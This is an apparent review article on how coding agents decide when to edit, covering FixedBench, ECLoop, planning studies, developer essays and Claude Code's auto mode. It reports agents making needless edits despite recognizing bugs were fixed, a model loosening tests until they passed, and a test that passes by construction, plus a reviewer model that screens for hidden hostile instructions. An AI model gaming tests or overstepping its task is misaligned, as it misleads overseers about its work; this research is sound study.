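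Gloaguen and colleagues ran five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, under favorable conditions. The project was ready to run, and the latest entry in its change history was the fix itself. The agents still made needless edits in 35–65% of the tasks. The researchers suspect that this action bias comes from training in which the right response is nearly always to change something.

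They then tried four prompts on two of the models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the fixed code alone, and how many ordinary tasks (with the bug still present) it solved with the same prompt:

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6, left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini, left fixed code alone | Sonnet 4.6, solved ordinary tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, solved ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
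| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

Reproducing a bug means making it happen, usually with a short test program. An agent that tries this on fixed code should find nothing wrong. But the third prompt continues "Then fix the issue", which implies that there is something to fix, and GPT-5.4 mini did worse with it than with the bug report alone. The fourth prompt removes that implication with the sentence "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes." That sentence accounts for most of the difference between 47.5% and 88.5%.

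Giving the models permission to abstain did not noticeably reduce how many real bugs either one fixed. GPT-5.4 mini did best on ordinary tasks when told to edit, solving 69.0% of them, compared with 60.8% when given only the report. Urging a model to act may therefore help a little when action is needed, though the margins of error on those two figures overlap.

The fourth prompt also worked when the agent had no change history and had to install the project's software itself. The prompt raised correct abstention from 52.5% to 85.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 50.0% to 72.9% for Sonnet 4.6. Better evidence without permission to abstain helped less. When the project included a test that covered the fixed bug, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 70.0% of tasks, up from 60.5%.

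ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich lab behind FixedBench, describes a similar experiment in a blog post. The experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer, less familiar projects. GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained in only 24% of tasks without extra instructions, 30% when told to reproduce the bug, and 77% when told that it could abstain. So the size of the action bias depends heavily on the tasks, and telling an agent to reproduce the bug may help slightly or do harm. Telling the agent that it could abstain produced a large gain in both experiments.

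### Agents that know the bug is gone and edit anyway

An agent might edit code that has already been fixed because it never found out that the bug was gone. In one run that ETH SRI describes, GPT-5.4 mini committed prematurely, changing how the Django web framework opens a PostgreSQL command line before running a test or looking at the project's history.

To see how common this was, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. People agreed with about 80% of the behaviors GPT-5.4 reported. When Sonnet had only the bug report, it checked the change history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly abstained and 31.4% of the runs where it made a needless edit. The corresponding figures for reproducing the bug before editing were 49.2% and 30.0%.

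With the prompt to reproduce and then fix, however, Sonnet recognized that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. So in at least 14% of runs, it edited the code despite recognizing that there was nothing to fix. When the prompt allowed it to abstain, it recognized the fix about as often (81.0%) and left the code alone in 80.5% of runs.

Most of the needless edits had little to do with the bug report. When agents were given only the bug report, 87.1% of the runs that ended in a needless edit included a change to something other than the reported bug, and 47.1% included a change that made no real difference to the program. In one run by another model, GLM-5, for example, the agent found the earlier fix, then imagined a bug in an unrelated part of the code and "fixed" it without checking whether the change did anything.

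More reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained in 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% of tasks at four effort settings, from low to extra high. That is a rise of 4.3 percentage points, while changing the prompt raised the rate by 28. With only four settings, even a perfect upward trend can't reach statistical significance, so the test can't rule out a small benefit. But the same model at its highest setting scored 60.5% in the main experiment, apparently under the same conditions. That is 5.3 points lower than in this test, a larger gap than the one between low and extra high effort.

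### Partly fixed bugs

Permission to abstain has a cost when the earlier fix was wrong. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks, applied a faulty patch written by the much weaker GPT-5 nano, and gave the agents the original bug report. Now the right response was to edit. This table shows how often the agents wrongly left the code alone:

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug report only | 70.7% | 77.3% |
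| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | 81.3% | 93.6% |

With an earlier agent's faulty patch in the code and only the bug report to go on, Sonnet solved 8.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3%. Without the patch, they solved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks. The patch made the bugs much harder to fix, mainly because the next agent treated the work as done.

Both models left the code alone more often when the fix was wrong than when it was right. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, and the partly fixed ones are all tasks that GPT-5 nano had failed. Still, an agent good at telling working code from broken code would show the opposite pattern. The fourth prompt made the agents more willing to abstain in both situations, but no better at telling them apart.

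The same agents solved most ordinary tasks with the fourth prompt, so they can tell an untouched bug from a fixed one, but they struggle with a bug that only looks fixed. A faulty patch may well handle the example in the bug report and fail on other cases. An agent that reproduces only that example will see nothing wrong, and the prompt allows it to stop there. A team using this prompt could ask the agent to test other cases too, but the experiment did not try this.

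### How ECLoop holds an edit

All those prompts let the agent decide whether it has checked enough. ECLoop, which Xu and colleagues published in July 2026, instead sits between the agent and the project and allows an edit only after certain events have appeared in the trajectory.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and an outline of the project and writes a list of conditions for the task. Each condition has four parts: the kind of action it applies to (an edit or the final submission), the piece of code it concerns, the event that must appear in the trajectory, and a yes-or-no test for that event. Ordinary software then links each condition to real functions and files, and discards any condition that it can't check. Some conditions, such as "Read the functions that call the one you are editing", can't be linked until the agent proposes an edit.

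At every step, ECLoop works out two lists of missing evidence:

U(t) = { conditions not yet met at step t }

U(t, a) = { conditions in U(t) that apply to action a }

ECLoop always shows the agent the first list, the global evidence gap, to guide it to what it still has to find out. If the second list, the action-specific gap, is empty, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, ECLoop holds the action and returns the list to the agent. It never holds actions that only gather information.

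In the slow customer page example, with invented function names, suppose the compiled conditions require the agent to read a function's callers before editing it and to run the page's tests before submitting. The agent opens get_orders, which fetches one customer's orders, and proposes adding a cache to speed it up. ECLoop looks up what calls get_orders and finds customer_page. The trajectory doesn't show the agent opening customer_page, so ECLoop holds the edit and tells the agent to read that function. The agent hasn't met the test condition either, but that condition applies only to submission.

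The agent now opens customer_page and sees a loop that calls get_orders once for every customer. It drops the cache and proposes rewriting the loop. ECLoop checks the new edit against its own conditions, which include reading whatever calls customer_page, and lets it through once the agent has met them. When the agent tries to submit, ECLoop holds the submission until the tests have run.

An agent can still add the cache, because ECLoop holds an action on the same target at most three times, then lets it proceed and records which conditions were unmet. Without this limit, an agent that could not satisfy a badly chosen condition would never finish. The agent could also open customer_page, overlook the loop and add the cache, because ECLoop checks only that the agent has viewed the code.

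### What ECLoop changed

Xu and colleagues ran all 500 tasks with and without ECLoop, using two models in two scaffolds:

| Scaffold and model | Pass@1 without ECLoop | Pass@1 with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
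| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

The gains range from 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points. Asking a model to reconsider often spoils about as many answers as it fixes, but ECLoop did far better. With GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent, it turned 31% of the failures into successes and 3% of the successes into failures. Some of those tasks would have switched anyway, because an agent's results vary from run to run, but chance is very unlikely to explain the overall gains (p < 0.001 in all four comparisons).

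Token use fell, even counting the tokens used to write the conditions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to avoiding the long, unproductive runs that tend to follow an unsupported edit. The reduction was largest for the weakest model in the simpler scaffold and close to zero for MiniMax-M2.5 in Codex CLI. MiniMax still gained about five points despite running at high reasoning effort throughout, so the extra reasoning had not made the checks redundant.

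The researchers also tried Self-Refine, which let the model revise its finished patch up to three times. GPT-5-mini fell from 56.2% to 54.8% and MiniMax-M2.5 from 75.8% to 74.0%. They conclude that a later review can't make up for decisions based on too little evidence. The drops are seven and nine tasks out of 500, which could be chance, so the safer reading is that reviewing the patch did not help. A model that never opened customer_page has no more information during the review than it had when it wrote the patch.

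To find out which parts of ECLoop matter, the researchers removed them one at a time on 100 of the tasks, using GPT-5-mini:

| Version of ECLoop | Tasks solved out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 68 |
| Without showing the agent the global list of missing evidence | 63 |
| Without updating the lists after each step | 59 |
| Without holding any actions | 58 |
| With a prose summary in place of structured conditions | 58 |

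A difference of five tasks could easily be chance in a sample this small, and a difference of ten is suggestive at best. Still, judging by the last two rows, a team could apparently get only part of the same benefit by writing good advice. Agents that received a description of the missing evidence but could ignore it solved about ten fewer tasks.

Shen and colleagues' restarted runs suggested that blocking edits would do little for an agent that had already adopted a wrong diagnosis while reading. ECLoop may succeed because each hold also gives the agent something to read. In the example, the agent stops blaming the cache because ECLoop sends it to the function that contains the loop. Simply telling it to wait would not have changed its diagnosis.

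The quality of the conditions depends on the bug report. People have checked the reports in SWE-bench Verified and removed the badly specified ones, but a customer who writes "the page is slow" gives the model little to work with, so it may leave out the condition that matters or add irrelevant ones. The same model also writes the conditions and repairs the bug, so it may overlook the same things in both steps. Xu and colleagues suggest having a stronger or independent model write the conditions.

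ECLoop might also do badly on FixedBench, where nobody has tried it. One kind of condition requires the agent to see the reported failure before it edits, but if the bug is already fixed, there is no failure to see. An agent that kept proposing a needless edit could still get it through on the fourth attempt. The agent also isn't told that doing nothing is acceptable, so combining ECLoop with the abstention prompt would be a natural next experiment.

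### Plans with missing and extra steps

Most scaffolds for coding agents include a plan in their instructions. The usual one has four steps: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch with tests. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined what happens when the plan changes. They analyzed 21,120 trajectories (an earlier version of the paper had 16,991) from four models in the SWE-agent scaffold, under eight sets of instructions. The main experiment used 497 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. This table compares the number of tasks solved with the result for the standard four-step plan:

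| Instructions | Tasks solved, compared with the standard plan |
| --- | --- |
| No plan | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, many fewer for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction step | Fewer for all four models |
| No validation step | Many fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
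| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch first, reproduce afterwards | Moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all four models |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan is worse than none. Results from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small support this. Without a plan, both models followed a workflow learned in training that resembled the standard plan, and their performance fell only slightly. With a plan that left out reproducing the bug, they reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan and solved notably fewer tasks. An incomplete plan can apparently keep a model from taking a useful step it would otherwise have taken.

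The conclusion does not fit every model. DeepSeek-V3 did worse with no plan than with a plan that left out validation. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly with the altered plans, but largely because it began writing tool commands in the wrong format, which made runs fail. This happened in 349 tasks when the plan left out reproduction and in 413 when the plan only added a closing summary. Asking for a summary is hardly a bad strategy for fixing bugs, so these results show that the model was fragile, but little about planning.

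Adding a sensible early step can also do harm. Programmers often run a project's existing tests before changing anything, but DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks when the plan it was given included this step. The long test output seems to have led it to work on the test environment instead of the bug. An estimate of an extra check's value should account for the attention it takes from the agent, as well as the time.

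A useful check can mislead an agent that carries it out badly. GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks only when it had no plan. Most of those successes were luck, and after Liu and colleagues set aside tasks whose results varied between runs, four such tasks remained for GPT-5 mini and 16 for Devstral-small. In the cases they read, the standard plan had led the agent to write an incorrect test for the bug and then repeatedly patch the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote the correct patch, which they suspect the model may have remembered from its training data.

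The reminders were the most consistently helpful change. As a run gets longer, the agent has more and more file contents and error messages to attend to besides the plan, and repeating the plan stopped agents from drifting into unrelated folders. This may be the simplest intervention in any of these studies, since it only inserts the same text again.

### Whether agents follow the plan

To measure how closely an agent follows its plan, Liu and colleagues combine three scores:

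PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned steps that the agent takes. Order is the share that it takes in the right sequence, counting only the first time it takes each step. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of steps that are not in the plan. In one example, an agent found a file, patched it and submitted the patch without reproducing or validating anything. It took two of the four planned steps, in the right order, and added none. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63, so an agent can get a moderate score even when it clearly commits to a patch too early.

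Successful runs followed the standard plan more closely than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear link, and GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely, though the difference was not significant. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, which it was more likely to fail. As in the trajectory studies, task difficulty distorts the comparison. The pattern suggests that GPT-5 mini adjusts how much it investigates, unlike the six agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined.

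When the researchers repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that models are less likely to have seen in training, plan compliance fell by 13% on average. They used only 31 tasks, each of which at least one model had already solved with the standard plan. This selection favors the standard plan, so the success rates on this test are weak evidence of which instructions work best.

### Plans from a stronger model

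Those plans were the same for every bug, unlike the ones agents write in plan mode. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured the effect of plans written for the particular task. DCAS is software that lets researchers run any model inside a scaffold, such as Claude Code, that was built for other models.

In a first test, two open models wrote their own plans before starting work in Claude Code and in OpenCode. Their Pass@1 rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points in all four combinations. In the main experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B did the repairs in Claude Code every time, and only the source of the plan changed:

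| Source of the plan | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- |
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The model's own plan added 5.4 points here, but only 1.4 points in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent. A gain of about two points is therefore more typical. A gain that small could be due to chance in any single comparison, but all seven comparisons showed an improvement.

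A plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 15 points. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this entirely to the quality of the plan, since the repair model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. But the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before writing the plan, while an agent without a plan had no such phase. All agents had at most 100 turns for the repair. The gain therefore combines the effects of planning and extra investigation, and nobody tested an agent that explored first but worked without a plan.

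A good plan may also contain most of the answer. If Claude Sonnet finds the loop on the slow page and writes "replace the query inside customer_page with one query for all customers", the smaller model only has to carry out the instruction. This division of work is useful for a team that wants to save money, because the expensive model does the diagnosis and the cheap one writes the code. But a gain from this setup is weaker evidence that writing a plan improves a model's own judgment. The second row is the relevant one for that question.

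Sonnet's plans worked better than those of Opus, the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet spells out its steps more fully, which suits a small model, or that its style fits Claude Code better. The gap is 9 to 18 tasks out of 500, so it may not appear again if the experiment is repeated.

They also trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on the planning phases of 576 successful runs by another model, GLM-4.7. It then solved 53.8% of the tasks without writing a plan first, up from 42.8%. Writing a plan gave it no further benefit (53.2%). This may be because planning phases consist largely of reading code, so the model learned to investigate better. But the comparison was with the model without this training, and examples of any successful work might have produced some of the gain.

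*Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) extends the idea of planning after investigating. In its method, SAGE, the agent first tries to fix the bug, then condenses the record of that attempt into a short plan with reasons and limitations, and then tries again using the plan. This consistently raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents solved. Part of the improvement may come from simply having a second attempt, but the plan also includes facts that an agent planning in advance would have had to guess, such as which tests fail after an obvious fix.

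### What bug fixes leave out

These experiments used different models and tasks, so their effect sizes can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that each method corrects a different fault. Telling an agent that abstaining counts as success helps when it already knows there is nothing to do. Requiring evidence helps when the agent would otherwise have edited without reading the relevant code. A plan helps to the extent that somebody investigated before writing it. Extra reasoning on its own helped little in the one experiment that varied it, which is consistent with Kraishan's tests of bias, and reviewing a finished patch did not help.

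These methods suit bug fixing unusually well because there is a failure to reproduce, the evidence is in the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The choice between a database queue and a message broker has none of these features. Nothing is broken, both options would pass the same tests, and the facts that should decide the matter, such as peak load and who will maintain the broker, may not be in the project. An agent could read every function that creates a background job, satisfy every condition in a system like ECLoop, and install the broker without comparing it with any alternative.

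Abstaining is also harder to define for a design decision. When a bug has already been fixed, abstaining means leaving the code alone. For the job queue, it could mean keeping the present system, asking for the load figures or declining to recommend either option, and the right choice depends on how much harm the delay would do. Xu and colleagues note that using ECLoop outside software repair would require new ways to represent evidence and to check whether the agent has it.

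A closer test of design decisions could give an agent the same choice several times, with a different peak load in the project's logs each time. This would test whether the agent weighs the tradeoff, which pass@1 on bug fixes can't measure. An agent that does should look up the load before it recommends anything, and its recommendation should change with the load.

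## What developers and companies report from practice

Developers often make design decisions like the job queue, and some have written about how models handle them. In these case reports, each writer describes their own work with nothing to compare it with, and some have a product to sell or explain.

### Three alternatives or a smaller question

Shayon Mukherjee, the software engineer who wrote the shayon.dev essay in June 2025, suspects that better models make premature closure more likely, because programmers look harder at an obviously flawed suggestion than at one that is 85% correct and neatly formatted. Mukherjee sees little danger in routine work with an established pattern, but architecture and performance problems often have several workable answers. For those, Mukherjee advises programmers to ask the model, "What are three different ways to solve this problem?" and to try to think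 of other options themselves. Mukherjee has also experimented with exploring a problem before consulting a model, which might take a few hours instead of 30 minutes.

One of the essay's examples is a function that notifies a list of users. It looks up each user separately, which is the N+1 fault again, and doesn't handle failures of the notification service. A reply titled *You're asking too little from your LLM* argues that the request was at fault. The programmer probably asked only for code to notify some users, without saying whether there were ten or a million. The reply suggests imagining a programmer friend taped inside a refrigerator box, with only a printout of the text the model would receive. If the friend couldn't give a good answer either, the problem is in the request.

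The writer therefore recommends smaller problems, requests that include every relevant constraint, and a standing instruction to write down assumptions, such as "assuming we're notifying ~1000 users". Writing down assumptions can expose a wrong guess that all three of Mukherjee's alternatives might share. But a small request can also hide the alternatives. The writer says that asking for a function that runs a database query or two and returns the result in a set format works every time. A function that fetches one customer's orders fits that description, and the customer page is slow because it calls that function once for every customer.

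Neither writer counts successes and failures. The reply's main evidence is that several readers pasted Mukherjee's flawed examples into a model, asked what was wrong and got the right answer. The model could evidently recognize the faults, but asking what was wrong implied that there were some.

### Considered choices and arbitrary defaults

Roland Leth, who develops iPhone apps and other software, writes in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (2026) that Claude Code's plans present considered choices and arbitrary defaults in the same confident tone. When reviewing these plans, Leth found that he corrected details but left alone the overall design, which the model had chosen in the first few seconds.

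For one of Leth's apps, Claude's plan kept the categories a user had created in the settings. That was a natural choice, and it would have worked for someone with only one phone. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. Settings don't sync between devices, so the list had to move into the app's main data model. That required a new way to delete categories, a setup step for the first launch and a way to identify the default category after the user renamed it. Claude could explain the problem as soon as Leth raised it, so it had the technical knowledge. It either had not considered a second device or had not known that it mattered.

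A passing test can make a mistaken premise harder to notice. In the same app, Leth and the model decided three times what should happen if someone reached the last step of a process without answering a required question, which the app's screens made impossible. The model wrote a test for this case, and the test always passed because it created the situation itself.

Leth recommends asking the model twice whether a design could be simpler, because it usually defends the existing design the first time. However, the model also tends to give in when Leth challenges something it got right, so its agreement is little evidence of who was right. Leth now has a rule that the model can't reverse a position on pushback alone and must explain why it changed its answer. The rule addresses a problem also found in the experiments, where models gave up right answers when challenged without a reason. But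 the model could invent a reason or ignore the rule. In another of Leth's apps, the model recreated the same small piece of code 20 times despite a rule against doing so.

### Whether people should still approve a plan first

Ayman Nadeem believed in planning enough to build Nuanced, a desktop coding app that asked users about ambiguities and wrote a lasting specification before any code. *Plan mode is dead* (September 2026) explains why the approach failed. Plans used to give agents precise instructions and help people understand what they were building. Nadeem thinks agents need those instructions less and less, because models can now explore a large codebase and make reasonable assumptions, while helping people understand matters more than ever. Nuanced's specifications did that badly because they were long and tedious, and early users had little interest in them. The workflow also made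 people finish thinking before they had seen anything run, even though trying something often raises the next question.

Nadeem had an interest in the opposite conclusion, which makes the admission more credible. It shows that people disliked one product's specifications, but the software may still have been worse without them.

The post set off an argument on the programmers' forum Hacker News that drew nearly 500 comments, according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). A developer who writes as Jeff cited that discussion in October in *N things I believe about coding with LLMs* (2026). Jeff used to believe in plan mode but now thinks models plan without being told to, and that reading the code exposes a wrong plan faster than reading the plan does. Jeff expects these opinions to be out of date within six months.

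In *Plan Mode Is A Trap* (2026), Tim Kellogg describes giving the same coding interview to 10 to 15 candidates, who could use any AI tools they liked. Those who planned longer also had a longer and more complex implementation phase, a correlation Kellogg calls "almost perfect." Kellogg doesn't know why. Planning may not have been the cause, since candidates who wanted a more ambitious app would have needed both a longer plan and more code. Armin Ronacher (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, 2025) never got into the habit of using plan mode because an early version kept asking for permissions Ronacher had already granted elsewhere.

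Boris Tane argues for planning in *How I Use Claude Code* (2026), written after about nine months of using the tool as the main way of writing software. Tane never lets Claude write code without first approving a written plan, and says this prevents wasted effort and keeps Tane in control. Aleinikov, a cloud engineer who now prefers to start without a plan, still uses plan mode for large restructurings and unfamiliar code.

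In *Stop Digging*, the programmer Edward Yang gives another reason to plan, based on older models. An agent told to build one feature may find midway that it should have changed something else first, but continue with the original task anyway. Yang once asked Claude Code to repair the tests for a simulation that had begun to give random results. It loosened the tests until they passed, when it should have proposed making the simulation repeatable. A plan can prevent some of these situations, but, as Nadeem also argues, an agent may discover the real problem only after it starts work. Yang suggests having a second model watch for signs of trouble.

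Both sides agree that the agent should investigate, but they disagree about whether a person should approve the result before the agent edits anything. The small gains measured when models planned for themselves cannot settle this, because no person reviewed those plans. Jeff's alternative, reading the code, also depends on what the person reading it is looking for. Leth's category list would have worked on one phone, so its code might have looked fine.

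Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, combines the two approaches in *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026). Shihipar starts most sessions by brainstorming, sometimes asking for four very different designs, then has Claude ask questions one at a time, starting with those whose answers would change the architecture. Next comes a plan that puts the decisions Shihipar is most likely to change at the top and the mechanical work at the bottom. If the agent has to depart from the plan, it takes the conservative option, records the change and continues. This makes the plan easier to read and revise, but the guide, published on Anthropic's blog, describes a personal routine and doesn't test it.

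### What Claude Code does by default

People seem to take plans more seriously than other requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted a small change, and the rejection rate doesn't show whether users catch the mistakes that matter.

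Anthropic published these numbers in August to explain why a second model would now review most actions in place of the user. It had also hired 1,053 testers and put one clearly dangerous command in each session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Auto mode has since become the default for terminal sessions and for the code editor VS Code on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Exceptions include organizations with a special configuration for medical privacy. Plan mode is still available, but users have to choose it.

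The reviewing model checks for actions that go beyond the request, affect unfamiliar systems or follow hostile instructions hidden in a file. An unnecessary index for the slow page would probably pass, because the user asked for a faster page. Auto mode therefore protects against dangerous actions more than against wrong diagnoses. Although auto mode discourages clarifying questions, Claude still asks them when the prompt explicitly relies on them, so a user who wants questions can request them in the prompt.

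Anthropic's course has engineers start in plan mode because otherwise reviewers don't see the work until the changes are finished, when rework is slow. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code describes another option, which is to let the agent try something risky and rewind to an automatic checkpoint if it fails. That makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo. But the checkpoints don't cover changes made through terminal commands, so rewinding would not remove an index the agent created that way.

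### Instructions that pull both ways

Some of the companies' advice corrects the habits of particular models. An older Anthropic guide, *Be clear & direct*, dealt with hedging. Asked for the best basketball player of all time, Claude named Michael Jordan only after the user insisted on a single choice. More recent guides contain instructions both to commit sooner and to investigate longer. The first, second, fourth, fifth and sixth rows of this table come from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, and the other two from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*:

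| Sample instruction, in summary | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Choose an approach and commit to it unless new information contradicts it | To limit long, slow thinking by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| If the user's intent is unclear, infer the most useful action and proceed | To make Claude more proactive |
| Give a recommendation instead of an exhaustive survey | To keep Claude Fable 5 from overplanning ambiguous tasks |
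| If the user's intent is unclear, offer research and recommendations, not edits | To make Claude slower to start changing files |
| Develop several competing hypotheses and track confidence in each | To handle complex research |
| Read the relevant files before answering questions about code | To reduce invented claims |
| Before changing a system, check that the evidence supports that specific action | To set boundaries on what Claude Fable 5 does |

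The second and fourth rows give opposite advice for the same situation, and Anthropic leaves the choice to the developer. The other rows conflict less than they seem to. The instruction to commit allows for new evidence, and the instruction to recommend doesn't apply to the model's private reasoning, where it can still compare options. However, users may never see that comparison unless they ask for it. The last row comes with a warning that describes premature closure well: a sign resembling a known failure "may have a different cause".

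Anthropic also advises against very detailed procedures. It says a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a step-by-step plan written by a person, and that instructions written for earlier models can make Fable 5's work worse. This supports Nadeem's view that precise plans matter less now, but Anthropic gives no figures to back its advice. In Anthropic's tests, telling the newer Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly no longer stopped it from thinking at medium effort or above, so the company recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

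OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives the example of an assistant that deletes every file when the user asks it to "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate". Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of an earlier version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists stating assumptions and asking questions as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, which context alone can override. OpenAI also wants its models to avoid steering users with an agenda, while still clarifying uncertain details and giving critical feedback.

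OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and revised it again in October. The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5.4 Thinking follows it 87% of the time on average, up from 72% for GPT-4o. The model could still do poorly on clarifying questions, which agents seldom asked in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

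Customers' preferences also affect how long a model deliberates. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company cut the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 because it had seen that users prefer faster responses. It made another small cut in February. In March, it enabled GPT-5.4 Thinking to show a plan at the start of its reasoning so that users can redirect the model while it works.

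## Studies of people who decide with a model's advice

People who want fast replies may also decide quickly. Even if a model sets out every consideration fairly, the reader can still accept the first option. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance, and measures that reduce one can increase the other.

### Developers who take the first suggestion

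*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of seven students and seven professional developers who programmed with models. Each worked for an hour on their own project, thinking aloud and using whichever model they liked, most often ChatGPT. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as reading a file or pasting in code, and labeled those that seemed to involve a cognitive bias, using 15 categories they had developed with a psychologist.

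They labeled 56.4% of the 808 actions that involved a model as biased, compared with 43.7% of the other 1,205. (The paper's abstract wrongly presents 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model. That share was 46.4%.)

Several categories describe developers settling on an answer too early. The most common, with 156 model-related actions, was "instant gratification", or taking a quick result despite the problems it may cause later. One participant pasted in styling code from ChatGPT without being sure it would work, and it overwrote the existing styles and broke the page. In another 102 actions, developers trusted a suggestion because it came from a machine. One pasted in ChatGPT's code without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until he got a version that ran without errors. Fixation on an initial assumption was less common, at 76 actions, but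 developers later undid 43% of those, the highest rate of any category.

The comparison does not show that models cause bias, because developers chose when to consult one and may have done so for harder or less familiar work. The label is also very broad, covering even saying "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot, which the researchers count as treating it like a person. Developers undid 29.8% of the biased model-related actions and 29.5% of all model-related actions, so the label hardly predicted wasted work. Developers may not have undone some bad decisions within the hour, but the study can't show how many.

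Zhou and colleagues surveyed 22 other developers about remedies. The developers suggested trying a problem before asking the model, writing tests first, reading code line by line before accepting it, and comparing several answers, much as Mukherjee advises. They also wanted models to explain tradeoffs, offer alternatives and ask clarifying questions. The researchers add that coding tools could require a confirmation or a short delay before generated code enters a project. Zhou and colleagues tested none of these ideas, but researchers in other fields have tested similar ones.

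### Evidence instead of a verdict

One line of work began with a proposal in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), which asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. Yet most decision-support software recommends an answer and then justifies it, as Bluster does.

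Miller objects that a recommendation interrupts the way people normally investigate. They think of a few possible explanations, look for evidence about each, and drop the ones that don't fit. A recommendation makes them decide whether to trust the machine instead, and tends to fix their attention on one answer. Miller proposes an alternative called "evaluative AI", in which the person suggests explanations and the software supplies evidence for and against each. A programmer who suspected a missing index might learn that the database scans the whole table, which supports the idea, and that the page sends 101 queries, which suggests another cause. Miller recommends this only for important decisions that a person is accountable for and that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring.

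Three years later, Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group had no help. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

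Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw only evidence, which is Miller's approach, took 48.5 seconds per decision, 68% longer than the 28.9 seconds taken by people who saw only a recommendation.

It did affect which mistakes they made. To measure this, Benk and Miller used two formulas from signal detection theory:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

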